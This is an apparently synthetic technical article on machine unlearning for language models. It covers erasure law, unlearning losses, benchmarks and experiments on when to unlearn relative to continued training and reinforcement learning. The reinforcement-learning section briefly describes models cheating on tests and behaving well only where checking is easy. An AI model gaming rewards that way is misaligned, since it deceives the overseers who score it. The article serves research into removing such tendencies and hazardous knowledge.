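# Interleaving unlearning with continued training

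## What unlearning does and where it meets further training

Machine unlearning means removing something a trained model has learned, which may be the influence of particular training records or a whole capability, such as answering questions about how to make a pathogen. The obvious method is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. Retraining a large language model for every request costs far too much, so researchers look for ways to adjust the existing model's weights (the numbers that training sets) until it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the data.

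The standard set-up applies unlearning to a finished model. In practice, developers usually keep training their models. Unlearning steps can then damage what the model is learning at the time, and later training can bring back what the developers removed.

### A model's life

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Continued pretraining keeps the same objective but uses newer or more specialised text, such as last year's news or medical journals. Instruction tuning then trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Periodic updates after release may repeat any of these stages. Each stage starts from the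 weights produced by the previous one.

*Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a continually trained model as a branching graph of versions, each of which depends on its predecessors and so, implicitly, on all earlier training data. A deletion request against one version therefore affects every version built on it, including those that other firms have fine-tuned. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), an expert report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators), describes the same dependence between single training steps, where an update that relied on one record shapes all the updates that follow. Subtracting only that update would leave its effects on later updates in place.

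### Records and capabilities

*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) divides the motives for unlearning into two categories. The first is access revocation, where a person or publisher wants to withdraw their data. The second is model correction, where the developer wants to remove something undesirable the model learned, such as toxic language or dangerous knowledge.

These call for different evidence. Somebody who revokes access can often identify the documents, and may want proof that they no longer influence the model. Nobody can list every document that contributed to a capability, so a developer who wants to remove one works from a sample of text on the subject and judges the result by what the model can still do. Liu thinks formal guarantees matter less in this case, since people already deploy models that they merely judge safe enough. But it is hard to decide exactly what to remove.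 Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, stress that much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, and that a model may combine harmless-looking pieces of information for a harmful purpose. Removing those pieces also harms legitimate uses.

Continued training widens the difference between deleting data and removing a capability. Suppose next month's data include a news story about a person whose old records the developer has removed. The earlier deletion may still stand, and whether the model may learn from the story is a separate question. But if next month's biology papers restore a dangerous capability, its removal has failed.

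Much of the pressure to unlearn personal records comes from European law. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, entitles people to have an organisation erase personal data about them "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. These grounds include that the data are no longer necessary, that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains, and that the processing was unlawful. The five exceptions include freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. Article 12 gives the organisation one month to report what it has done, plus two more where the complexity and number of requests make that necessary. People may withdraw consent or object to certain kinds of processing at any time, so requests arrive regardless of the training schedule.

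The number of erasure requests is harder to estimate. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) calls erasure one of the most frequently exercised data rights, yet most of the 764 organisations in its survey had received no erasure requests in two years. More than half of those organisations were public bodies, and larger organisations generally receive more requests, so the survey is a poor guide to how many the provider of a popular chatbot should expect.

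Lawyers also disagree about what the right requires for a model. Graßhoff and colleagues cite scholars who hold that a person can insist on full retraining, because no other method has a proven guarantee. They contrast this view with guidance from the French regulator, CNIL, that the very high cost of retraining can justify a refusal. Cheaper, less certain methods are a middle option between full retraining and refusal.

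### What counts as removed

The training data $D$ consists of a forget set $F$, which is the part to remove, and a retain set $R$, which is the rest and on which performance should stay the same. When the target is a capability, developers usually assemble samples for both sets, and neither has to be a subset of $D$. Utility means performance on everything the model is supposed to keep.

The classical standard is retrain equivalence: the unlearned model should behave like one trained from scratch without $F$. Training involves chance, in the order of the data for instance, so the comparison has to be between distributions of models. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) gives a definition that borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one record can affect a result. Let $A(R)$ be the outcome of training on the retain set alone, and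 $U(M;F,R)$ the outcome of running an unlearning procedure on the trained model $M$. The procedure is an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearner if, for every measurable event $B$,

$$\Pr[U(M;F,R)\in B]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[A(R)\in B]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two sides exchanged. Unlearning is exact when $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, and approximate otherwise. To get a feel for the scale: with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, no property of the model can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

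Exact unlearning does not always require full retraining. In a scheme called SISA, the developer splits the data into $N$ separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their outputs. A deletion then requires retraining only one shard's model, which takes roughly $1/N$ of the computation. Liu notes that the reasons for scaling up modern models are also reasons not to split the data and model this way. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that SISA also does not help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

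So most work on language models aims for approximate unlearning, whose goal Qiu and colleagues state more loosely: the model should no longer memorise the content of the forget set and should preserve everything else. This is partly because hardly anyone can afford the retrained model needed for a proper comparison. Also, according to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the result of local unlearning (methods that use gradients from the forget set only) depends on the order of the model's training stages, so no local method that ignores that order can match a retrained model in every case.

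### The basic losses

Ordinary training lowers the loss

$$\ell(\theta;S)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\,[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(x)$ for the probability the model assigns to a text $x$ from the set $S$. A gradient is the direction in weight space in which a loss rises fastest, and a training step moves a little way against it.

Gradient ascent turns the sign around on the forget set and minimises

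$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=-\ell(\theta;F).$$

This loss has no lower bound, because a text's log-probability can fall without limit. The push to lower it does not weaken as the text becomes less likely, so a long enough run wrecks the model. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites mixed results from earlier work. One team made a model forget examples from the Enron email collection with little damage, but another badly hurt the model's general performance when it targeted highly toxic comments.

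The usual first repair adds ordinary learning on the retain set, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the developer cares about keeping it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA+R}}=-\ell(\theta;F)+\lambda\,\ell(\theta;R).$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forgetting term itself. It treats forget-set texts as answers that the model should disprefer, and compares the current model with a frozen copy, $p_0$, from before unlearning began:

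$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift. In NPO, each text contributes the same gradient as in gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, where $r=p_\theta(x)/p_0(x)$. The multiplier starts at 1, where $r=1$, and shrinks as the text becomes less probable under the model. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that Lee and colleagues use, it is about 0.54 once a passage's log-probability has dropped by 10, and about 0.013 after a drop of 50. A retain term can be added as before.

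Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer, $h_0(x)$ the same in a frozen copy of the original model, $u$ a fixed random direction of length one and $c$ a scale. Averaged over the tokens of each text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\|^2.$$

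The left-hand term pushes the model's internal state towards noise when the forbidden subject comes up. The right-hand term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the state as it was for everything else.

Three tests recur in this literature:

- TOFU consists of question-and-answer pairs about fictional authors whom GPT-4 invented; the experimenter fine-tunes a model on them and then tries to remove some.
- MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores six things: word-for-word recall, factual knowledge, traces that the text was ever in the training data, utility, and how the method copes with larger forget sets and with successive requests.
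- WMDP has more than 4,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.

TOFU and MUSE are suited to testing the removal of records, and WMDP to testing the removal of a capability. TOFU has the advantage of a ready-made reference, since the model before fine-tuning had not seen any data about the invented authors. But success on TOFU probably overstates how well a method works, because Liu considers fine-tuning data much easier to unlearn than pretraining data. None of the three benchmarks, in its basic form, trains the model on anything new between unlearning and evaluation.

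### Forgetting that nobody requested

Neural networks also lose old abilities without any unlearning. Training a network only on new material can make its performance on earlier material collapse, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. This happens because old and new knowledge share the same weights, and the loss on the new data contains no term that preserves the old knowledge.

Further training alone does not amount to deletion. Liu lists it among the techniques tried in a 2023 unlearning competition, where some entrants trained on the retain set and hoped the model would forget the rest. The model forgets whatever the new data do not rehearse, which may not be what the request named, and a fact that overlaps with the new data may survive. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that the information has left the weights, because a little more training can sometimes restore it. Nobody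 knows exactly which data the model forgets first. Liu gives two plausible intuitions: examples from early in training should be easy to remove because the model has already half forgotten them, or hard to remove because so much later learning depends on them.

### Three ways to schedule both

Unlearning and ordinary training disturb each other because they change the same shared weights. Let $N$ be the update data, the new text on which the model trains during or after unlearning. Let $g_N$ and $g_F$ be the gradients of the ordinary loss on $N$ and on the forget set $F$, and let $\eta$ be the size of a small step. One step of gradient ascent on $F$ changes the loss on $N$ by about $+\eta\,g_N\!\cdot g_F$, and one training step on $N$ changes the loss on $F$ by about $-\eta\,g_N\!\cdot g_F$. When the product $g_N\!\cdot g_F$ is positive, as one would expect for texts on related subjects,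 unlearning makes the new text harder to learn, and training on the new text makes the forget set easier to recall. This two-way effect is called interference. When the product is close to zero, a step on either set has little effect on the loss on the other.

A developer can still choose when to run unlearning relative to further training. For example, a provider might train its model on new text for 10,000 steps at the start of every month and, on 1 March, have a forget set that it has not yet unlearned.

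The provider can alternate learning and suppression. After every 100 learning steps on the March text, it inserts one suppression step, a single unlearning update on the forget set, for a total of 100 suppression steps over the run. This spreads the interference over many small updates, and the learning steps after each one may repair the damage. They may also undo the forgetting, so the ratio of learning to suppression steps and the step sizes matter.

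The provider can also keep the two separate and unlearn at the boundary between stages. It might unlearn from February's model and then run the whole March update, but the update's 10,000 learning steps may gradually undo the removal. Or it might run the update first and unlearn just before release. No training then weakens the removal before release, but users also get any damage it did to the March material, since no later training repairs it. The same choice arises over longer spans, such as whether to remove hazardous knowledge before or after instruction tuning.

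With a running series of requests there is no single forget set. March brings one, April another, and the model at the end of month $t$ is

$$\theta_t=U\big(A(\theta_{t-1};N_t);F_t\big),$$

with $A$ now standing for further training from the previous month's weights, and $U$ for unlearning that month's requests, whether at the boundary as written here or by alternation during the update. By the end of December, nine more updates and nine more removals lie on top of the one from March.

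Liu suggests that a provider could collect erasure requests and satisfy them together at the next periodic retraining, perhaps once a year. Lee and colleagues describe a case where deadlines prevent this. Alice asks for erasure and Bob asks 31 days later. A provider with 30 days for each request must unlearn Alice's data first, then unlearn Bob's from the resulting model. The two-month extension in Article 12 can ease the problem where requests are complex or numerous, but it is too short for yearly batches.

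## Choosing the point in training at which to unlearn

The timing of unlearning determines how much other training happens between learning a forget set and removing it, and how much happens after the removal. Most of the controlled evidence is about the training between learning and removal.

### One forget set in four positions

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He, Goyal and Arora fine-tuned five pretrained Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages. The instruction stage used 4,000 requests with good answers. The knowledge stage taught the model about TOFU's invented authors. The maths stage used 8,000 school-level word problems with worked solutions from GSM8K. The safety stage used 4,500 unsafe questions, each paired with an answer that began by declining to help.

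The forget set was the refusals from the safety stage. A real developer is unlikely to want to remove these, but the stage is realistic and its removal is easy to measure. The researchers kept the other stages in a fixed order and put the safety stage first, second, third or last, which gave 20 fine-tuned models. They unlearned the refusals only after all four stages, in one pass through the forget set, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO (a variant of NPO without the comparison with the frozen copy). All three are local methods.

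The forget score is the drop in the average log-probability of the standard refusal and 20 rephrasings of it, so a higher score means more forgetting. Under gradient ascent the scores were:

| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 7.893 | 5.341 | 6.346 | 0.178 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.851 | 7.203 | 8.217 | 2.920 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.621 | 0.146 |
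| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.330 | 10.082 | 8.143 | 0.547 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.119 | 1.368 | 2.704 | −0.855 |

A score of 7.893 means the probability fell by a geometric mean factor of about 2,700, and a score of 0.178 means a factor of about 1.2. The same data and unlearning procedure produced both results. The rows cannot be compared with one another because the two largest models unlearned at half the learning rate. The negative entry for Qwen2.5-14B means the refusals became more likely on average.

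In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the model forgot least when it had learned the refusals last. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. They name one exception, Qwen2.5-1.5B under SimNPO, which scored 1.893 with the refusals last and 0.738 with them first. Their results also contain a second exception, Qwen2.5-14B under SimNPO, which scored 0.991 with the refusals last, 0.24 with them first and 0.64 with them second. The earlier positions show no comparable pattern. Under gradient ascent, Llama3.1-8B forgot most when the refusals came first, while Qwen2.5-14B forgot very little with the same order.

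The position of unlearning in training also affected the model's other abilities. For Qwen2.5-14B with gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on GSM8K's test problems differed by about 28 percentage points between the best and worst positions. The difference was about 24 points for Llama2-13B.

A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one wording of a harmful answer also makes a paraphrase less likely. The researchers took 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers, and trained Llama-3.2-3B on these three sets of responses in all six possible orders. They then unlearned one of the harmful wordings. Both wordings became less likely in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first. In the other four, only the targeted wording became less likely. The experiment used one model and 40 prompts, so the result may not generalise,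 but it suggests that unlearning can look equally successful on the target text and still differ in its effect on paraphrases, depending on when the model learned that text.

### Why the order leaves a mark

Yu and colleagues prove their impossibility result for a much simpler model, linear regression with more weights than examples. Let the rows of $X$ be the $k$ forget examples, $y$ their correct answers and $\eta$ the step size. Gradient ascent on the average squared error changes the weights by

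$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top(X\theta_{t-1}-y).$$

Now take two models that trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between their weights before unlearning. Both models follow the rule above. Subtracting one update from the other cancels $y$, because the two forget sets are the same, and leaves

$$\Delta_t=(I+M)\Delta_{t-1}=(I+M)^t\Delta_0,\qquad M=\frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X.$$

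Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. $M$ only stretches vectors that lie along certain directions in weight space, each by a fixed factor called the direction's eigenvalue. In a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, every unlearning step multiplies the gap by $1+\lambda$. With an initial gap of 0.01 and an eigenvalue of 0.1, the gap after 50 steps is $0.01\times1.1^{50}$, or about 1.17, so gradient ascent moves the two models apart. Ordinary training uses descent, which on the same examples would flip the sign and multiply the gap by 0.9 at each step, bringing the models closer and leaving a gap of about 0.00005. In directions that the forget examples do not affect, the eigenvalue is zero and the gap does not change.

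The remaining steps relate this to retrain equivalence. If the data come from continuous distributions, the two orders leave some gap in the growing directions with probability one. On a sufficiently large test set, this gap appears as a difference in predictions. If both unlearned models matched one retrained model to within an average squared difference of $\varepsilon$, they would differ from each other by at most $4\varepsilon$. The gap eventually exceeds this bound, so at least one of them does not match the retrained model to within $\varepsilon$.

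The theorem shows only that the paths eventually separate, so it does not settle what happens in a short run. In the example, the gap after five steps is only 0.016, and practitioners usually stop early because long runs of gradient ascent ruin the model. For language models, most of the evidence comes from the experiments, where the paths separated within a few steps, even for some pairs of Llama models that had started with almost identical predictions.

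Deleting the safety stage from any of the four sequences leaves the same three stages in the same order, so all four models share a retrained reference, apart from the randomness of training. If the remaining stages came in different orders, each order might need its own reference, since retraining in stages would itself give different models. But the researchers did not set out to find which position of the safety stage brings the unlearned model closest to the shared reference, so their results don't show which position is best by the classical standard.

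The result also does not cover unlearning that uses retain data, such as RMU or gradient ascent with a retain term. It does not cover training that prepares the model for later deletion, or certified procedures, which give formal guarantees under stronger assumptions about the model or the available data. It applies only to methods that ignore the training history. The provider that trained a model can usually use that history, though an outsider who downloads the model may not be able to.

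### Why recency is a poor reason to wait

The results do not support training the model on something else first to make the forget set easier to remove, although the recency effect might seem to suggest doing so.

Slower forgetting often went with better utility. For Llama3.2-1B under gradient ascent, the researchers scored utility on the TOFU authors as 1 minus the change in the average log-likelihood of the correct answers. The model that had learned the refusals last scored 0.622, while the others scored −0.705, −0.270 and −1.916. The researchers measured all four after the same amount of unlearning, and a model that has barely changed will have lost little of anything. Testing whether recent data are harder to remove cleanly would require continuing every run to the same forget score and comparing utility there. The pattern also did not hold when the researchers raised the learning rate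 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to five times its usual value. The model that had learned the refusals last was still the slowest to forget them, but it suffered the worst damage.

The design does not quite match the developer's decision, either. Yu and colleagues varied when the model learned the data but always unlearned it at the end. A provider whose model has just learned some records has to choose whether to unlearn them before or after further training. The experiment tests only the second option. Unlearning them now, even if slow, could still be better than leaving them in place while three more stages of training build on them.

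There is also no settled explanation for the effect. Yu and colleagues suggest over-training, because learning rates usually fall towards the end of a stage, so a model that has just trained on the forget set fits it very closely. The linear case shows how this could slow gradient ascent. The error on the forget examples grows by a factor of $1+\lambda$ per step, so with $\lambda=0.1$ a model with an error of 0.01 needs about 24 steps to reach the point where a model with an error of 0.1 begins. But over-training cannot be the full explanation, because models that started with the same fit still diverged. If it were, a couple of dozen more steps would be enough, and there would be no reason to delay unlearning for months.

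Research on memorisation does not settle the question. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) agrees with earlier experiments in which more strongly memorised examples were harder to unlearn, which would fit the over-training explanation. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) derives the opposite for a small two-layer image network trained on examples that each mix a shared signal with their own noise. In that setting, a network that relies on the noise in individual examples can forget them more easily than one that has learned the shared signal. Natural text contains both shared patterns and details specific to single examples, so it is unclear which result should carry over to a language model.

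### Preparing the model in advance

A provider that expects deletion requests can change its training to make them easier to meet. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ready2Unlearn*, divide the training data into revocable data, such as users' posts, and stable data, such as public reference works. During preparation, they take a trial step of gradient ascent on the revocable data, see what it does to the model, and then adjust the original weights so that a real step of this kind will work well later. With $F$ for the revocable data, $R$ for the stable data and $C$ for other text in a similar style to $F$, the objective to minimise is

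$$-\ell(\theta^+;F)+\lambda_1\ell(\theta^+;R)+\lambda_2\ell(\theta^+;C)+\lambda_3\ell(\theta;D),\qquad \theta^+=\theta+\alpha\nabla\ell(\theta;F).$$

$\theta^+$ denotes the weights after the trial step, when the loss should be high on the revocable data and low on the stable data. The term for $C$ pushes the model to forget details specific to the revocable data, such as a password in an email, rather than features that all emails share. The last term preserves the model's performance before anyone asks for a deletion.

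The method works only with gradient ascent, and the provider has to guess correctly which data people will revoke. In image classification tests, a prepared model fell to 50 per cent accuracy on the class it was meant to forget while the comparison models still averaged around 75 per cent. One comparison model trained on all the data for the first half of the run and only on stable data for the second half. It also forgot faster than a model with ordinary training, which is consistent with the recency effect, though the experimenters were not looking for it.

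Duan and colleagues also tested when the preparation should happen. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and used 4 of them for preparation, placed in the first, second, third or final quarter of the run. Later preparation generally led to faster unlearning, probably because ordinary training moves the weights away from their prepared state. Preparation at any of these points was better than none. In a separate test, they always placed preparation at the end and varied its length from 2 to 20 epochs. Longer preparation consistently helped.

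For a model with monthly updates, this suggests preparing at the end of each update and expecting the benefit to wear off during the next. Duan and colleagues found that preparation added an average of 13.7 per cent to training time across the models and tasks they measured. Their main experiments included language models of up to 3 billion weights, but the timing test used only the digit classifier, so the benefit may not last as well through 10,000 learning steps in a large language model.

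### Using checkpoints from before the data arrived

Providers routinely save checkpoints, copies of the weights at different moments in training. If one was saved before the model trained on any of the forget set, the provider can retrain from it without the unwanted data. Qiu and colleagues class this as training-time unlearning. The later the checkpoint, the less training the provider has to repeat. If the model saw the data early, retraining this way takes almost as much training as starting over.

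Model State Arithmetic, or MSA, which Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Past*, introduced, uses the old checkpoint without repeating the later training. Let $\theta_0$ be a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set, and $\theta_D$ the current model. The provider fine-tunes a copy of $\theta_0$ on the forget set, which gives weights $\theta_1$. The difference $\theta_1-\theta_0$ estimates what the forget set does to a model that has never seen it, and the provider subtracts a multiple of it from the current model:

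$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}}=\theta_D-\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0).$$

One can add back a similar vector computed from retain data. The compute required depends on the size of the forget set, regardless of how long ago the model learned it.

MSA can work even with a checkpoint from much earlier in training. Rezaei and colleagues tested it on OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from its pretraining on about 4 trillion tokens. In one test, they trained the model on false statements about well-known people and things, which cut its accuracy on questions about them from 49.76 to 37.60 per cent. MSA raised accuracy to 47.80 per cent with the latest checkpoint and to 45.67 per cent with one from 3.5 trillion tokens earlier. The early checkpoint did worse on TOFU, where the model kept only 64 per cent of its answers about the retained authors, compared with more than 80 per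 cent with later checkpoints. The researchers think that false statements leave an unusually distinctive trace in the weights, so the first test may overstate how well old checkpoints work in general.

In most of these tests, the model unlearned the data immediately after learning it, which is the hard case according to the recency effect. Rezaei and colleagues tested a more realistic schedule by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU, then on about 20 million tokens of web text, and only then using MSA to unlearn a tenth of the authors. They scored how often the model no longer gave the original fact (forgetting) and how often its answer matched that of a reference model trained without those authors (recovery). The forgetting score was 0.83 with a checkpoint from before TOFU, the same as the reference model's, and 0.73 with a checkpoint from after TOFU, even though the later checkpoint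 was closer to the final model. Recovery was at best 0.45, against 0.98 for the reference model, so MSA mostly stopped the model from giving the removed facts but did not make it answer as if it had never learned them.

So the provider needs a checkpoint saved before the data entered training, not just a recent one. If it must delete records in March that were first used in January's update, it needs December's model or an older one, because February's has already been trained on them. It also needs an index of when each document entered training, which Rezaei and colleagues recommend keeping. With the checkpoint and the index, the provider has less reason to rush the removal or to postpone it.

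### Before reinforcement learning or just before release

The argument for unlearning before reinforcement learning applies mainly to tendencies, such as deceiving users or cheating on tests. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Suppose a model cheats on one attempt in 1,000 and the scoring procedure doesn't detect it. In a million attempts, training will reward cheating about 1,000 times. If unlearning first reduced the rate to one in 10 million, the model would probably never cheat in that run, so training would have no cheating to reinforce.

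An obvious objection to early removal is that a developer who can recognise cheating can penalise it during reinforcement learning. A gradient-ascent step on an unwanted answer is already very close to a negative reward. If the developer cannot recognise cheating reliably, unlearning has to rely on the easy cases, and the model may learn to behave well only where checking is easy. Defenders of early removal can answer that penalties tend to hide a behaviour, which later changes to the model may expose again, whereas a deeper removal from the weights might last. But tendencies are harder than facts to separate from general ability. The argument for early removal is based on how reinforcement learning works, and no direct comparison of the two orders supports it. Early removal seems most useful where developers know what they want to remove but expect their scoring procedure to miss it.

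Some unlearning has to wait until after training, because the faults it targets only show up in the trained model's answers. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) takes unsatisfactory answers from a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning and traces them to particular training data. It first unlearns those data from the reward model, the network that scores answers. It then fine-tunes the language model on the affected prompts using the corrected scores, while limiting how much its other answers can change.

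The case for unlearning last is stronger when the knowledge is dangerous. *BLUR* (2025) notes that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text can bring back biosecurity knowledge that a model had unlearned, so every training stage after unlearning is a risk. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) applies unlearning to chat models after their training is finished. The main threat it considers is a malicious user who reaches the model through an API, which gives no access to the weights, so the user cannot train the model further. The provider can unlearn, test the result and serve exactly the version it tested. If the provider publishes the weights instead, other people can continue training the model after the unlearning.

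*The WMDP Benchmark* also gives an idea of how much damage users would see if it were left unrepaired. The paper reports unlearning from Yi-34B-Chat, a model with 34 billion weights, using a method that, like RMU, works on activations. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent, where guessing would give 25. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it fell from 72.9 to 69.0. That average can hide larger losses in particular subjects. In a smaller model, accuracy held up in general biology and computer science but fell sharply in introductory virology and computer security.

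The two cases are compatible because they concern different targets. A developer could remove a tendency before reinforcement learning and remove dangerous knowledge just before release. Doing both would damage the model twice, and the developer would still need to test for the tendency again at the end.

### What developers disclose

No major AI developer seems to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 at what point in its production pipeline unlearning takes place. Anthropic comes closest, on its Alignment Science Blog. It says that removing harmful information after pretraining is challenging because existing methods can struggle to do so without impairing other capabilities. Its researchers instead used a classifier to find and remove harmful text from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. This is the earliest possible intervention, and it leaves nothing to unlearn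 as long as the filter catches everything and later data do not reintroduce the subject.

The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists pretraining, further training on various tasks and tool use, demonstrations of correct refusals, a fixed safety message in the API, and filters on users' input, but not unlearning. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, sorts the methods by whether they act on the training data, the weights or the deployed system, and recommends combining them because each fails in its own way. Anthropic's filter acts on the data, and xAI's safety message and input filters act on the deployed system. xAI's refusal training changes the weights, but it teaches the model to decline a request rather than removing the knowledge needed to answer it.

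These documents are weak evidence about actual practice, because a model card is a summary and a developer that handles erasure requests or removes a narrow capability may have no reason to mention it there. Still, a provider that has to schedule unlearning today has no published example from a large production model to follow, and has to rely on experiments with much smaller models and much shorter training histories.

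## Alternating forgetting and learning steps during fine-tuning

A developer who unlearns during an update, instead of before or after it, has to combine two gradients. Let $a$ be the gradient of the learning loss, the ordinary loss on the update data, and let $b$ be the gradient of the forgetting loss, the loss that the unlearning method minimizes. For gradient ascent, $b=-g_F$.

### How one step undoes another

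Interference takes the same form for any forgetting loss as for gradient ascent. To first order, a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on either loss changes the other by $-\eta\,a\cdot b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the gradients of the two losses. When $a\cdot b$ is negative, each step raises the other loss.

Take a model with only two weights, a learning gradient $a=(1,0)$ and a forgetting gradient $b=(-1,1)$. Their dot product is $-1$. A forgetting step lowers the forgetting loss by $2\eta$ and raises the learning loss by $\eta$. Projection removes the part of $b$ that lies along $a$:

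$$b'=b-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|^2}\,a=(-1,1)+(1,0)=(0,1).$$

A step against $b'$ leaves the learning loss unchanged to first order, but it lowers the forgetting loss by only $\eta$, half as much as it would fall without projection.

In general, projection keeps a fraction $1-\cos^2\varphi$ of the progress, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. A mild conflict, with a cosine of $-0.1$, removes 1 per cent of the progress, while a cosine of $-0.9$ removes 81 per cent. If the gradients are exactly opposed, as with $b=(-1,0)$, then $b'=(0,0)$ and no update remains. This is a problem for gradient ascent, which comes closest to that case when the forget set and the update data resemble each other, for instance when a provider is deleting old records about a person who also appears in this month's news.

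The table gives the first-order effect of several ways to combine the two gradients in the example, in multiples of $\eta$.

| Update | Direction | Change in learning loss | Change in forgetting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning gradient alone | (1, 0) | −1 | +1 |
| Forgetting gradient alone | (−1, 1) | +1 | −2 |
| Sum of the two | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Projected forgetting gradient alone | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
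| Learning gradient plus projected forgetting gradient | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Each projected against the other, then added | (0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | −1 |

The sum matches the projected gradient only because of the numbers in this example. With a forgetting gradient of $(-2,1)$, the sum would be $(-1,1)$ and the learning loss would rise.

In the fifth row, projecting the forgetting gradient protects learning from forgetting, but the learning gradient still undoes all of the forgetting. The last row avoids this by also removing the part of the learning gradient that conflicts with forgetting, which halves the speed of learning. The same operation extends to more than two aims, so a provider with a series of deletion requests could also project against the earlier ones.

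### Sums, alternation and projection

A weighted sum of the forgetting and retention losses, as in gradient ascent with a retain term, prioritizes neither goal. The right weight may change during a run because the two gradients change in size and direction. Each update needs gradients for both the forget and retain data.

Strict alternation takes a step on either the forgetting or the learning objective, recomputes the gradient, and then takes a step on the other. With plain gradient steps of equal size, one step on each has the same first-order effect as one step on their sum, so any advantage must come from something else, such as the fresh gradient, the ratio of the two kinds of step, or the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). The ratio determines which objective gets priority. Each update processes one batch of data instead of the two needed for a step on the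 sum, so it takes about half as much computation.

*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) compared alternation with projection on image generators. The alternating schedule paired each step of plain gradient ascent on the unwanted images with one ordinary training step on the rest. A small model of handwritten digits stopped producing the digit 1 within a few steps, but the schedule ruined its images. The Fréchet distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 20.7 to 266.9. On a model of celebrity faces, the same schedule led to blank white pictures.

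They then projected the retain gradient instead of the forgetting gradient, removing the component that affects the forget set from ordinary learning steps. This gives priority to forgetting, because learning is not allowed to undo it. To first order, these steps also cause no forgetting, so the method should be slow. It kept the digits intact, with a distance of 23.0, and took about a second to remove the digit 1, compared with 0.025 seconds for the alternation that wrecked the model.

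UNO itself tries to change the angle. It adds a penalty to the retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UNO}}=\ell(\theta;R)+\beta_o\cos^2\vartheta,$$

where $\vartheta$ is the angle between the ordinary gradients on the retain and forget sets. Lowering this loss moves the weights to a place where the two gradients are closer to perpendicular. Retention comes first here, as the main loss, and the penalty carries the forgetting. The gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives of the loss. Software can compute the products it needs without ever storing the full matrix, but each step still took 20.5 milliseconds on the digits, against 7.1 for projection, and 175.7 against 18.3 on the faces.

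UNO can reach the forgetting target sooner even though each step takes more computation. It removed the digit 1 in 0.055 seconds. On the faces, where the target was to stop generating men, it needed about half a second, while projection had not reached the target after more than 10 seconds. The times were closer on the largest model, an image generator with 675 million weights that had to draw labradors when asked for golden retrievers. UNO took 6.4 seconds and projection 7.6, but the times varied enough between runs that it is uncertain which method is faster. The cosine between the ordinary gradients started at about 0.8 in that task, so a projected gradient-ascent step would have kept only 36 per cent of its progress.

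This kind of speed is measured by what the model generates, which is a limited test. When Mandal and Gottwald trained the face models on 20 of the forgotten images for 50 updates, the forgotten class came back 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as in a retrained control. In the digit models, it came back much less than in the control. Each result comes from a single attack with 128 generated images.

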